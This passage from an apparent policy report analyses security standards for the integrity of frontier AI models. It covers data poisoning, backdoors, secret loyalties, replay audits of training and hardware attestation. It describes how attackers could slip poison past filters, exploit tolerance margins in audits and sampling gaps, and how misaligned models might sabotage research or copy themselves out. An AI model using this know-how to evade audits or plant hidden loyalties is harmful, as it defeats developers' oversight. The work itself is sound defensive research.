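Some of the measures for protecting secrecy also protect integrity. At ISL3, the developer fixes the versions of outside software and audits them. At ISL4, it makes the builds of its key software reproducible, so that two machines working from the same source code produce identical files. If someone has secretly changed one of the files, the two will differ. RAND includes these measures because a tampered library can leak secrets, but it can also alter a model.

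Compartments are a bigger problem, because someone investigating a poisoned model may need to follow a batch of data from collection to deployment, and under ISL5 rules there might be no employee with access to the whole route. Hashes could help, since an investigator can compare the hash that left one compartment with the hash that arrived in the next without reading either file. But the investigator has to see a filter to judge whether a change to it made sense.

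The precedent is encouraging but limited, because RAND hasn't yet applied its levels to an attacker who succeeds by changing something rather than by learning it.

### What the SL5 draft already covers

The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues goes further in this direction. It names confidentiality, integrity and availability as its objectives, and counts a model's inputs among the assets to protect because an attacker could use them to plant a backdoor. Its 43 controls are grouped into 10 families, the largest of which cover protecting systems and communications (11 controls) and the supply chain (9).

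Thiergart and colleagues wrote the draft as an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that high-security organisations commonly use. An overlay repeats the text of a control, fills in the blanks that NIST left for each organisation, and adds guidance. For example, one NIST control requires an organisation to examine data that passes between security domains for "unsanctioned information", and lets the organisation define that term. Thiergart and colleagues define it as poisoning attempts, jailbreak attempts (inputs meant to get round a model's safety rules) and adversarial examples (inputs designed to make a model err). They also tell developers to treat poisoned training data as malicious code, so that the usual procedures for updating detectors, raising alerts and handling false alarms apply to it.

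The argument for extending NIST's existing security controls is practical. NIST wrote them for ordinary computers, but a few added words would make some of them cover model tampering. A security team that knows the catalogue would then have to learn only the differences.

The table sorts the draft's main measures by purpose, including those for the isolated weight enclaves.

| Measure | Effect on theft | Effect on tampering | Main purpose |
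|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated staging and screening of outside data | Can stop inputs that would make a model leak | Stops the poison that detectors recognise | Integrity |
| Only signed code in weight enclaves | Blocks unapproved programs that copy weights | Blocks unapproved programs that alter weights | Integrity |
| Start-up and execution checks on AI chips | Stop altered chip software from exposing memory | Stop altered chip software from running other code | Integrity |
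| Two-person approval for operations on weights | One insider can't copy them alone | One insider can't change them alone | Integrity |
| Inspection of hardware components | Can find implants that leak data | Can find implants that disable other safeguards | Integrity |
| Cap on data leaving weight enclaves | Makes copying a large model too slow | None | Theft |
| Shielding of rooms and racks | Blocks signals that escape from equipment | Almost none | Theft |
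| No connection to outside networks | Removes remote routes out | Removes remote routes in | Both |
| Vetting and monitoring of staff | Makes it harder to place or recruit a thief | Makes it harder to place or recruit a saboteur | Both |
| Encrypted links between sites and between chips | Hide the data | Reveal changes to the data | Both |

On a rough count, about 35 of the 43 controls would hinder both thieves and saboteurs, though to different degrees. About three guard almost exclusively against leaks: the cap on outgoing data, the shielding, and a ban on wireless devices, cameras and microphones in secure rooms. About five deal almost exclusively with hostile data coming in. Some of NIST's wording explicitly covers both purposes. Its control on encrypted transmission lets an organisation choose to prevent disclosure, detect changes or both, and Thiergart and colleagues choose both.

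This count somewhat overstates how well the draft protects model integrity, because many of its integrity controls protect machines and programs in order to keep the weights secret. For example, Thiergart and colleagues worry about composition attacks, in which an intruder combines small operations that the developer has approved individually and uses them to carry data out. They suggest that the chip's built-in software could check the order of the operations, or that developers could merge operations into larger blocks and verify that these don't leak data. An attacker who wants to change a model may not need a composition attack, because the developer's own signed training program is designed to alter the weights. If someone gives that program a poisoned batch of data, every check on the code still succeeds.

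The draft deals thoroughly with two of the seven subjects on Banerjee and Aarne's list: access with multi-party authorisation and the monitoring of insiders, both of which are also standard defences against theft. It requires a record of which detector screened which data, but not a full history of the data's origin. It also requires AI chips to prove which software they started with, but not which model or system prompt they are running. None of the 43 controls specifically requires a developer to compare served weights with an approved hash, sign its checkpoints or show which behavioural document it used in training.

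This is excusable because Thiergart and colleagues limited the first version to measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. They want developers to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029. A company can start hashing its weights much sooner than it can finish a building, so a hashing requirement can wait for a later version. They also say the draft leaves out many controls from existing government baselines that SL5 will need.

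The draft's threat model includes misaligned or compromised AI models that sabotage research or try to copy themselves out. Thiergart and colleagues think the defences against foreign states cover much of this danger, but they also explicitly leave measures specific to misaligned AI to future versions.

### Opposite rules for secrecy and integrity

Computer scientists noticed in the 1970s that secrecy and integrity call for opposite rules. That decade, David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of MITRE, a research organisation that works for the American government, wrote rules for computers that hold secrets at several levels. Under their model, a program may read only files at or below its own secrecy level, and may write only to files at or above it. The write rule prevents a program with access to secrets from copying them into a public file.

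Kenneth Biba, also at MITRE, reversed both rules for integrity a few years later. In his model, each program and file has a trust level. A program may read only from files that are at least as trusted as itself, so that bad data can't mislead it, and may write only to files that are no more trusted than itself, so that it can't corrupt anything better. If *S* stands for secrecy level and *T* for trust level, the rules are:

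| Model | A program may read a file if | A program may write to a file if |
|---|---|---|
| Bell-LaPadula (secrecy) | *S*(program) ≥ *S*(file) | *S*(program) ≤ *S*(file) |
| Biba (integrity) | *T*(program) ≤ *T*(file) | *T*(program) ≥ *T*(file) |

A program that trains a frontier model on web pages has a high secrecy level because it handles the weights. It also needs a high trust level because it writes the weights, and banks or ministries may later rely on them. A web page is public, and a stranger may have written it. Bell and LaPadula's rules let the program read the page, since reading it reveals no secrets. Biba's rules forbid this because the page is less trusted than the program.

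Biba also described a looser version, in which a program may read anything, but its trust level drops to that of the least trusted thing it has read. After reading its first web page, the training program would be no more trusted than that page and could no longer write to trusted weights. Under either version, a developer can't train a trusted model on the open web.

The usual solution is to let something, such as a filter, raise the data's trust level. The filter examines the page and, if it finds nothing wrong, passes on a copy with a higher label. This breaks Biba's rule, because the filter reads untrusted material and produces trusted material, so it needs an exemption. Secrecy rules need the reverse exemption, since somebody has to be allowed to declassify documents. NIST mentions trustworthy "regrading mechanisms" for changing such labels, and the staging area in the SL5 draft works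 as one.

The exemption makes sense only if the filter is good enough. Thiergart and colleagues don't trust today's detectors against sophisticated attackers, so their draft would raise the trust level of some data on weak evidence. They describe their protection against theft, a cap on outgoing data, as a hard limit that works even if an intruder gets past every detector. The draft has no comparable limit on poisoned data, and it is hard to think of one as long as developers train on text written by strangers.

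A standard can cover both secrecy and integrity, but it has to grade them separately. If a file's secrecy level always matched its trust level, a program could read only files at its own level, because Bell and LaPadula forbid reading anything higher and Biba forbids reading anything lower. Some files also need a high level of one and a low level of the other. A published document of behavioural rules is public but should be highly trusted. The samples of detected poison that Thiergart and colleagues want developers to keep for analysis should be secret, so that attackers don't learn which ones the detectors caught, and untrusted, so that nobody trains on them.

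### Two terabytes out, one megabyte in

The difference between the two problems is also one of size. Suppose a model has a trillion weights and the developer stores each in two bytes. A thief then has to move

*1,000,000,000,000 weights × 2 bytes = 2 terabytes*

out of the building. For poisoning, Banerjee and Aarne cite an Anthropic experiment in which 250 documents of about 1,150 tokens each were enough to plant a backdoor in models of up to 13 billion weights. A token is a word or part of a word, and takes up about four bytes in English text. Somebody who wanted to repeat the attack would have to move

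*250 documents × 1,150 tokens × 4 bytes = 1.15 megabytes*

in. The thief has to carry well over a million times as much as the poisoner.

At RAND's SL3 limit of 400 kilobytes an hour, the thief would need about 570 years. Sending in the 250 documents would take less than three hours if the same limit applied to incoming data.

A stricter limit on incoming data wouldn't prevent poisoning, because the developer has to bring in the legitimate data as well. A training set of ten trillion tokens takes up about 40 terabytes. Thiergart and colleagues point out that their cap on outgoing data assumes a model much larger than the outputs that have to leave the enclave. If so, the cap can block theft of the model without disrupting ordinary work. A poisoning attack, however, is tiny compared with the ordinary traffic, so someone has to inspect what the data contains, which is much harder than measuring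 its volume.

Not all tampering involves so little data. An intruder who brings in a whole replacement model has to move as much data as a thief, and a developer might notice two unexplained terabytes. Secrets can also be small. A signing key may be only 32 bytes, so a cap on outgoing data doesn't protect it, and Thiergart and colleagues require special hardware to store the keys on AI chips. But such a cap is the best-known defence against the theft of large models, and it has no equivalent against poisoned text, so anyone who extends the levels to cover poisoned text will need a different kind of control.

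### Attackers who don't fit the scale

RAND's scale is based on the assumption that attackers with more money, people and time can do more, so higher levels need stronger defences. This holds for breaking into a data centre but less well for poisoning public data, since a hobbyist can put text in a public code repository for free.

RAND's method of assigning defences to levels would put screening for poison in SL1 if experts gave amateurs even a small chance of poisoning a model through public text. The lowest level would then include a problem that Thiergart and colleagues consider unsolved at the highest level. Banerjee and Aarne avoid this by starting at SL3, but leaving out weaker attackers seems odd when their leading example of a successful attack is one by a lone security researcher who planted text in public repositories.

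An attacker's resources still matter somewhat. Banerjee and Aarne expect terrorist groups to manage only crude poisoning of public datasets, which is easier to detect, while an insider who has studied the filters can write poison designed to get past them. A standard could therefore grade screening by how much the attacker knows. Filters at a low level would have to catch crude attacks by strangers, while filters at a high level would have to catch poison from people who had read their code. This would keep RAND's five levels but base them partly on the attacker's knowledge.

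Attackers who target integrity also tend to have different motives from those who steal weights. The first integrity level is supposed to stop OC3 attackers, a category defined by crime syndicates and insiders. Yet Banerjee and Aarne don't rank financially motivated criminals among the main threats to integrity, because these criminals can make more money by stealing weights or extorting ransoms. They worry more about insiders. An SL3 for integrity could therefore reasonably focus mostly on insiders, although readers would expect from the name that it protects equally against both groups. Misaligned AI systems, another of their four main threats, have no obvious place on a scale based on attackers' budgets and staff numbers.

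The scale still has some use for tampering. Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers, and the difference between an agency that can spend $10 million on an operation and one that can spend $1 billion still matters. But whoever writes the integrity levels can't just copy RAND's five attacker categories and replace "steal" with "alter".

### Open-weight models and shared costs

Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, as IBM does with its Granite models. Once a model is public, measures that only prevent copying of its weights lose their purpose. Tampering before publication is still possible and may do more damage than tampering with a closed model. A company that discovers a backdoor in a model on its own servers can replace the model, but it can't recall copies that other people have downloaded and built into their products. On the other hand, publication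 lets outside researchers search the weights for backdoors, which they can't do with a closed model.

A single combined level would suit such a developer poorly. RAND's levels are cumulative, so a company that gives its weights away could never reach SL3 or SL4, however carefully it protected its training. If it tried to comply anyway, it would pay for safeguards it doesn't need. Under the SL5 draft, racks in weight enclaves must weaken escaping signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. The cap on outgoing data could also prevent the company from training one model at several sites. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that multi-site training may be infeasible under their rules, and suggest one speculative solution, in which staff carry updates between sites once a day on encrypted drives.

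It would be better to grade theft and tampering separately, much as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues grade weights and insights. They let a developer aim for WSL4 for its weights and only ISL2 for its insights if it thinks spies are more likely to go after the weights. An open-weight developer could similarly claim SL1 for weight theft and SL4 for tampering. It would still have to keep some things secret, including its signing keys and the details of its data filters, and protect these to the SL4 standard. Separate grades would also help buyers, who might take a plain "SL4" to mean that someone had checked a model for tampering when the assessment covered only theft.

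The main argument for keeping separate grades in one standard is cost, because the most expensive parts of the SL5 draft help prevent both theft and sabotage. Under the draft, only people with the highest of five clearance grades may enter the secure rooms unescorted, and two of them must be present at all times. Candidates fill in a disclosure form modelled on the one for American government clearances, and for the top two grades the company also interviews them and their references. It then screens everybody again every 13 to 18 months, depending on the grade. A company would hardly want to do this under two slightly different sets of rules. The building requirements overlap too, since the same walls keep out thieves and saboteurs.

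Chips may be the strongest example. Memory isolation, signed chip software and attestation serve both purposes, and Thiergart and colleagues want developers to request them early in the design phase. A chipmaker is more likely to act on one agreed list than on two sent a year apart, and a developer who learns too late that integrity requires another feature may have to wait for the next generation of chips.

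## The case for grading the record of training

RAND's levels grade a developer by the attacker it could probably withstand. That is hard to check, because an assessor can't stage a test attack with a thousand spies over several years. Another approach is to grade developers by what they can prove about how they made a model. Such a scale runs from developers who can show only the finished weights to those who can show that specific data and code, and nothing else, produced the weights.

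Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has described three situations, Plans C, B and A, that could serve as the rungs. Under Plan C, a company audits the finished model by testing its behaviour and examining its internal workings. Under Plan B, it also prevents anyone from replacing a widely deployed model with one that has different weights or a different system prompt. Under Plan A, it also keeps a tamper-proof record of all the training data.

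Davidson offers these plans as a frame for research in which one team tries to poison a model and another tries to catch it, and the plan determines what the defenders have to work with. He didn't propose them as security levels, but that is a natural interpretation because each plan includes the one before it and blocks the easiest attack the earlier plan allows. Under Plan C, an attacker can ignore training, wait for the audit to finish and then swap in a model that he has fine-tuned to be secretly loyal. Davidson suspects that frontier companies are in this position now. Under Plan B, the attacker has to plant the behaviour before the audit, and it has to survive the audit. Under Plan A, the poison also has to be in the recorded data, where filters may catch it before training and auditors can search for it afterwards.

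Davidson regards Plan B as a stopgap that he expects will eventually fail to stop the worst poisoning attacks reliably. He thinks it more likely than not that companies will have reached Plan A by the time such attacks could be catastrophic, because very capable AI systems could do much of the engineering, but he expects Plan B if superhuman AI arrives within a few years. Even under Plan A, an attacker who gets hold of half-trained weights could fine-tune a copy to be secretly loyal, work out how its weights differ from the original's, and then search for innocent-looking data that would push the original in the same direction. Davidson suggests that companies treat any data created midway through training with extra caution.

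The word "all" makes Plan A hard to meet, because a tamper-proof log doesn't reveal batches that nobody entered in it. The top grade therefore requires both a tamper-proof record and some evidence that the record is complete. The hashes, signatures and write-once storage described earlier can largely provide the record, so achieving the top grade depends mostly on showing that it is complete.

### What software builds can prove

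Software developers already have a scale of this kind, Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA). It covers the build, the process that turns source code into an installable package. An attacker who controls the build machine can add something to the package that appears nowhere in the source code. SLSA's *Build* defines four levels, which the table lists with a possible counterpart in AI training. The counterparts extend the idea and are not part of SLSA.

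| SLSA level | What the producer has | Problem it addresses | Possible counterpart in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build L0 | Nothing | None | Finished weights without records |
| Build L1 | Provenance showing how the package was built | Mistakes, missing documentation | A list of datasets, code versions and settings |
| Build L2 | Signed provenance, generated by a hosted build platform | Tampering after the build | The training cluster signs the list together with the final checkpoint's hash |
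| Build L3 | A hardened build platform | Tampering during the build | The people who run the job can't alter it or forge its record |

Davidson's plans follow a similar order. Plan B deals mainly with tampering after training, as Build L2 does, and Plan A deals with tampering during training, as Build L3 does. Both scales still depend partly on who the attacker is, since a record that is safe from a disgruntled researcher may not be safe from the cluster's administrator. But an assessor can inspect a signed record, and can only guess whether an attack by a foreign state would succeed.

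SLSA also moved from a single sequence of levels, numbered 1 to 4 in an early version, to separate tracks. Version 1.0 dropped the source code requirements to concentrate on builds, and version 1.2 brought source code back as a separate track. The second level of that track covers history and provenance, and the third covers continuous enforcement of technical controls. According to SLSA's *Security levels*, separate tracks are meant to recognise progress on one aspect of security without waiting for progress on an unrelated one.

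Grades for AI training would benefit from the same change. If Davidson's plans were read as a single scale, a company that has recorded all its data but can't yet prevent swaps would get the lowest grade, the same as companies that have recorded nothing. The first company is in a much better position because it can add hash checks to its servers next month, while the others can't go back and record data they have already used.

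The comparison with software works because building a program and training a model both turn a large set of inputs into a file that nobody can easily read, and the recipient wants to know that the file came from those inputs and no others. But the comparison fails in at least three ways. First, tracing a program to its source code is useful largely because people can read the source code, and nobody can read ten trillion tokens of training data. Second, SLSA's higher levels rely on a build platform that keeps its own records, out of reach of the programmer who requests the build, but a frontier developer may run its own cluster and employ the people an auditor would want to keep away from those records. Third, anyone with modest equipment can rebuild an ordinary program and compare the two files, but training a frontier model takes months, and a second run with the same data, code and settings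 usually ends with different weights.

### Why two identical runs differ

The last difference comes from rounding. Computers store each number to a limited precision and round after nearly every operation, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DASH*, give an example in single precision, a common format that keeps about seven significant digits:

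*(10⁸ + 10⁻⁶) − 10⁸ = 0*

*10⁸ − 10⁸ + 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁶*

In the first line, the small number disappears when the computer adds it to the large one. A graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip developers use for training, splits a sum among many small processors. In its fastest mode, it adds each partial result as soon as that result is ready, so the order of addition varies from run to run. A difference in the last digit of one gradient then changes the weights slightly, which changes the next gradient, and so on through the rest of training.

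The differences can become large enough to measure. In experiments with small language models in *Error Diffusion Replaces Latent Weights* (2026), runs with the same settings and random seed ended with losses that differed by up to about 0.02 nats (the usual unit of loss). An auditor who repeats an honest run will therefore get a different hash, and can't treat the mismatch as a sign of tampering.

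The remedy is to compute every sum in a fixed order, which forces some processors to wait for others. Qiang and colleagues studied the backward pass of attention, which computes the gradients for the mechanism that relates the words of a text to one another. In a widely used implementation, the deterministic mode cuts the speed of this step by up to 37.9%. By rearranging the work so that processors wait less, they made the deterministic version up to 1.28 times faster. They expect that making the other main operations deterministic would slow them only slightly when training uses large batches.

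Some large developers already use deterministic software for reasons unrelated to security. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company's report on its model, describes deterministic software for pre-training, post-training and inference with "minimal performance overhead". It recommends the software for debugging, where engineers can repeat a failed step exactly to find out why it failed. The overhead claim is the company's own, but it weakens the objection that no frontier developer would accept the lost speed.

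But determinism on one machine isn't enough for every auditor. *OPEN-1B* (2026), by Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues at Gensyn, a company that builds tools for distributed machine learning, distinguishes determinism from reproducibility. A deterministic computation gives the same result each time on the same machine with the same software, while a reproducible one gives the same result, to the last bit, on different kinds of hardware. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) notes that the deterministic mode of PyTorch, the most common training software, guarantees identical results only for one release on one platform. An auditor would therefore need the same chip model and software version as the developer, which might be possible to borrow this year but hard to find in ten years.

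Reinforcement learning, the training on graded answers described earlier, is harder to audit because the model itself writes the answers. An auditor who can't reproduce them has to trust the transcripts, and an attacker could insert some that the model never wrote. Reproducing the answers is awkward because a server may add numbers in a different order depending on how many other requests it is handling. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) credits Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, with tracing much of the variation in models' answers to this effect in 2025. The fix slows computation, but another team later reduced the slowdown to about 34%.

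Generation and training also usually run on different software, which computes slightly different probabilities for each word. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) makes the probabilities identical to the last bit, even if the developer splits the model across a different number of chips for each. *Detent* (2026) aims to make reproducible generation nearly as fast as ordinary generation. Researchers want to remove the mismatch mainly because it harms training, so auditors may get reproducible transcripts as a by-product.

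### Replaying a segment between two checkpoints

An auditor can test a training record without repeating the whole run. The auditor can choose two saved checkpoints, start from the earlier one, carry out the recorded steps on the recorded data and check whether this produces the later one. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) describes a version in which the developer records hashes of the data and the checkpoints, and the auditor tests a sample of the transitions between checkpoints.

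The order of events matters. In *SciCheck* (2026), a scheme for verifying training runs in science, the procedure goes as follows:

1. The developer divides the run into segments and saves a checkpoint at each boundary.
2. At the end of each pass through the data, the developer combines the hashes of the checkpoints into a single hash and publishes it on a ledger. From then on, he can't change a checkpoint without the auditor noticing.
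3. A random number that didn't exist before publication picks the segments for the audit, so the developer couldn't have known which ones to keep honest.
4. The auditor verifies the hashes for a chosen segment, loads its first checkpoint and reruns the steps.
5. He measures how far his result lies from the developer's final checkpoint, relative to how far the weights moved during the segment.

The auditor has to use separate machines. A cluster that an intruder controls could repeat its own tampering and confirm it.

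In early versions of this method, known as proof of learning, honest reruns didn't match exactly, so the auditor had to accept results that were merely close, and attackers could exploit that margin. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), which adapts the method to enforcing rules on AI training, Shavit notes that other researchers had already found ways to fake the original version's evidence. Of two systems from 2026, one eliminates the margin and the other measures it carefully.

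Donaghy and colleagues trained Open-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion weights, on 400 billion tokens with software that gives identical results on NVIDIA chips, Apple chips and ordinary processors. The software always adds numbers in the same order. Where one type of chip rounds extremely small numbers to zero, the software makes all the others do the same. It computes each random number directly from the seed and the number's position, so the result doesn't depend on how many chips share the work. The order of the training data also follows from the seed alone. The audit program repeats the work of the original 48 GPUs on a single device, one GPU's share at a time, and adds up the gradients in the same order as the cluster did. If even one bit of the result differs from the published hash, something about the record is wrong.

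This precision made training much slower. On the same machines, ordinary PyTorch processed 1.136 million tokens a second, while the reproducible version processed about 217,000, roughly a fifth as many. Hashing the model's whole state at every step reduced that to about 169,000. At these speeds, PyTorch would have finished the run in about four days, while Open-1B took nearly 28. Donaghy and colleagues partly blame the slowdown for the model's weak results, because it limited them to a tenth as much training data as a comparable open model had. They expect to eliminate most of the delay from hashing by moving that work onto the GPU.

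Replaying all 80,957 training steps of Open-1B would also take several years on a single H100, the type of chip Donaghy and colleagues used to train it. At the speed they report for eight GPUs, one H100 would need about 15 minutes to replay a typical step, and about a day to replay the 100 steps between published checkpoints. They therefore want many volunteers to check different intervals. Because each interval starts from its own checkpoint, 810 people with one H100 each could finish in a day or two. A frontier developer is unlikely to invite volunteers, but its internal auditors could divide the work among machines in the same way.

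Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, instead accept that honest reruns differ and try to establish by how much. They replay honest training on ten types of GPU and record the whole distribution of differences between the gradients, from smallest to largest, because an average could hide an attacker's large change to a few of the numbers. They then triple these differences to leave a safety margin. An auditor replays a segment of training and rejects it if the gradients differ by more than the tripled values at any point in the distribution.

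The test of the margin assumed an attacker who knows it exactly and adds as much malicious gradient as it permits. This attacker changed 86% of the targeted answers of Qwen3-4B, a small language model, when there was no check, and none when the check was used. An older check, which measures only the overall distance between two sets of weights, let the attacker change all the targeted answers when the segments were 2,000 steps long. These figures apply only to segments that the auditor replays.

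With a committee of five auditors each replaying 5% of the segments, the system required 14.3% more computation. That increase is small enough for a frontier developer to consider, but Su and colleagues measured it while adjusting only 25 million of a model's 4 billion weights. They warn that the margin may not hold after large changes to the model, software or hardware. They also exclude attacks on the state of the optimiser, the part of the training program that decides how far to move each weight.

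Determinism on the developer's own type of hardware looks like the better choice for a frontier standard. It is far less demanding than Open-1B's full reproducibility and, unlike a tolerance, leaves an attacker no margin to exploit. Auditors have to use the same kind of machine, but an internal audit team or an on-site assessor could probably arrange that.

### Two exabytes, or a 5% chance

A developer who wants to allow replay has to decide how many checkpoints to keep. One copy of the trillion-weight model from the earlier example takes up two terabytes. If training lasts a million steps, saving the weights after every step requires

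*2 terabytes × 1,000,000 = 2 exabytes*

and saving them after every thousandth step requires

*2 terabytes × 1,000 = 2 petabytes.*

Two exabytes would fill 100,000 hard drives of 20 terabytes each, but two petabytes would fill only 100, which any company able to pay for training such a model could afford.

The weights alone aren't enough for a replay, because most optimisers also keep running averages of past gradients and use them in every step. Open-1B's optimiser stores two such averages for each weight, at four bytes each. Stored the same way, a complete checkpoint of the trillion-weight model would take ten bytes per weight, or ten terabytes. The thousand checkpoints would take ten petabytes, which is still affordable, but saving every step in full would take ten exabytes.

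Su and colleagues found a similar saving in a simulated million-step run with far fewer trainable weights. Keeping a checkpoint every 2,000 steps instead of every step reduced storage from about 91 tebibytes to 46 gibibytes. *SciCheck* saves even more by letting the developer delete every checkpoint that the random draw doesn't select, so the disk never holds more than the checkpoints from one pass plus the selected segments.

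Replay is the more serious expense. Suppose the million steps form 1,000 segments, an attacker has tampered with one of them, and the auditor replays 50 chosen at random. His chance of picking the right one is

*50 ÷ 1,000 = 5%.*

If an attacker tampered with one of a run's 1,000 segments, an auditor would have to replay 950 segments to have a 95% chance of finding it, which takes almost as much computation as the original run. Random replay works better against an attacker who tampers with more segments. If the attacker tampered with 20, replaying 50 segments at random would find at least one of them about 65% of the time.

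Poisoning may not require much tampering. The 250 documents that planted a backdoor in Anthropic's experiment contain about 290,000 tokens, and Open-1B processed 4.7 million tokens in a typical step, so all 250 would fit in a single step. A backdoor planted so abruptly might not survive the rest of training, but an attacker could improve its chances by planting it near the end.

Su and colleagues address the problem of small samples by having the company that does the training pay a deposit, which it loses if it fails an audit. In their example, which assumes that everyone maximises profit, a deposit of about $493 is enough to make cheating unprofitable when 5% of the segments are audited. This may deter a cloud company tempted to skip some of the work it was paid for. But it won't deter a state that spends $10 million on an operation, especially since the training company would lose the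 deposit, not the state.

Auditors could also use tests that take less compute than replay to decide where to look. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud call their version of the record a proof of training data. They consider replay practical only for a small subset of segments and combine it with tests that can cover all of them, such as looking for jumps in the loss or unusually large changes in the weights. Another test lets an auditor tell whether a model has just trained on the data in the record, because models tend to fit recently seen examples especially well. But Donaghy and colleagues object that a test of this kind could miss a backdoor planted with a few documents. In Su and colleagues' comparison, an adaptive attacker stayed within the limits of the memory test and still changed 86% of its targets, as many as with no test.

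A standard might therefore set different rules for different stages of training. Replaying all of pre-training would nearly double the cost of the most expensive models. Replaying every step of a short fine-tuning run on a small private dataset would cost much less, and would check a stage where an insider can do a lot of damage with little data.

### What attestation adds

Hardware could supply evidence about every step without anyone repeating it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how NVIDIA's version of attestation, the signed start-up measurement, covers the GPUs and the protected part of the server's main processor. The signatures can be traced to the manufacturer, and the system encrypts data sent between the chips.

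Applied to training, this would let an auditor confirm that the approved program was running on genuine chips. If that program hashes every batch it loads and every checkpoint it saves, and signs the list of hashes with a key that only it can use, an engineer can't feed it unlogged data without breaking the hardware or finding a flaw in the program. The auditor must trust the chipmaker, but no longer risks picking the wrong 50 segments.

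Producing the evidence takes hardly any time. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports that attesting a system with an H200 GPU takes about 1.2 seconds. Running the model in protected mode adds more time. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports a slowdown of under 7% for a language model with 8 billion weights and close to zero for one with 70 billion. These slowdown figures are for inference, in which a model answers questions. In training, thousands of chips exchange gradients at every step, so the overhead may not be the same.

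*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) proposes a compromise for clusters whose GPUs lack this protection. Full-scale training inside a protected processor is often impractical, according to the paper, especially for large models. Its design therefore keeps the weights, the optimiser and the random numbers in the protected processor, leaves the heavy gradient calculations to the unprotected GPUs, and recalculates a random sample of their results. A developer could use this design on existing chips, though the sampling could again miss an attacker who tampers only once.

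Commercial chips also remain open to physical attack, which the survey describes as a trade-off for their speed. A bank that rents a model from a distant data centre can tolerate this weakness. It matters more at a frontier company, where the suspects may be the company's own technicians, who can open the racks. The measurement at launch also can't rule out that an intruder later exploited a flaw in the approved program. Replay on separate machines would expose both kinds of tampering if it covered the right segment. A developer could attest the whole run and replay a sample, and an attacker would then have to defeat the hardware and also hope that the sample missed the segment they tampered with.

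So whether the top grade is achievable depends on how strictly the standard defines it. Today, developers could keep a tamper-proof record of all the data they know about, though this would require storage and be inconvenient. Within a few years, they could make large runs deterministic and replay samples of them, perhaps sooner if DeepSeek's description of its overhead is accurate. Proving that no unrecorded data entered a frontier run at any step still costs more than anyone would pay, unless one trusts the hardware.

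### Poison in the record

Even a perfect replay shows only that the recorded data and code produced the recorded weights. If the data was already poisoned when it was scraped, the replay will reproduce the poisoned model exactly, and the audit will pass. Donaghy and colleagues concede that their method doesn't eliminate biases from a model. They claim only that an auditor can be certain which biases may be present, because the auditor knows exactly what the model trained on. That certainty is less useful than it sounds, because the auditor would have to go through 400 billion tokens.

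The main objection to grading the record of training is that a company can keep a complete record and still train on poisoned data. This is correct for the attack that requires the least access, in which a stranger publishes poisoned text and waits for a company to train on it. A company could earn the top grade for a model that a hobbyist had backdoored through a public code repository. The grade would mean that the company knows what data went into the model, but buyers might easily take it to mean that the data was harmless.

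A training record makes poisoning easier to repair. Suppose a developer learns that a batch used at step 600,000 of a million was poisoned. If it saved a checkpoint every thousand steps, it can go back to the last one before that step, remove the batch and repeat the rest of the training, about 40% of the run. Without the record, the developer wouldn't know which step to go back to and might have to start again. The record also shows which other models trained on the same batch, or on text that the compromised model wrote.

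Records also let auditors use tools developed after training ends. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to run automated tests on every checkpoint during training, covering both the model's behaviour and its internals. If developers keep the checkpoints, they can repeat this with better tests in later years. For example, if a new test finds a hidden behaviour in the finished model, an auditor could run the same test on a thousand saved checkpoints, discover that the behaviour first appears between the 612th and the 613th, and search only a thousandth of the data. The search won't always narrow this much, because a behaviour may build up slowly from documents scattered throughout the run. Davidson also expects saved data to help auditors, who could look through it for hints about what to test.

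The value of this depends on how soon the better tools become available. In the scenario that opens Banerjee and Aarne's report, the developer discovers nine months after release that its coding model has been planting security flaws. Rolling back the model would be relatively easy, but banks, defence contractors and government agencies have been installing its code all that time and can no longer tell which parts are safe. A good record would let the developer train a clean replacement sooner, but wouldn't repair the code already installed.

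Keeping checkpoints also increases the risk of theft. The last few hundred of the thousand may be nearly as capable as the finished model, so a spy would need to steal only one of them. Deleting most checkpoints, as *SciCheck* permits, removes this danger but prevents the developer from rolling back to them or auditing them later. A developer could keep the hashes of all the checkpoints permanently and store the weights of perhaps one in ten offline, encrypted with a key that no single employee holds. For the model in the example, the hundred complete checkpoints would take up one petabyte, and rolling back would mean repeating at most 10,000 extra steps, or 1% of the run.

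## The case for guarding against insiders and AI systems

Hashes, signatures and replays compare what happened in training with what somebody approved, so they offer little protection against the person who gives the approval. A chief executive who wants a model to favour him can have poisoned examples approved, signed and logged like any other data, and a replay of the run will still match. A third approach to integrity therefore guards against the people and AI systems that already have authority over the pipeline.

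*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) proposes a research agenda on secret loyalties, which are an AI's undisclosed dispositions to serve a particular actor, called the principal. Examples of principals include hostile states and executives at AI companies. The agenda places loyalties along two dimensions, which Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarises. Activation breadth is the range of situations in which the loyalty is active, and action-space breadth is the range of things the model may do for its principal. The table gives examples of the extremes.

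| | One fixed action | Whatever the model thinks best |
|---|---|---|
| Active only on a trigger | Plants a particular security flaw after seeing a password | Helps its principal in any way it can after seeing a password |
| Active all the time | Always recommends one company's products | Looks for chances to help its principal in every conversation |

Banerjee and Aarne would describe a model that plants a flaw when given a password as having a basic backdoor. They call a loyalty "sophisticated" when the model is always looking for chances to act on it. So far, researchers have deliberately built only narrow loyalties. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes the first, which auditors largely missed when they could only question the model.

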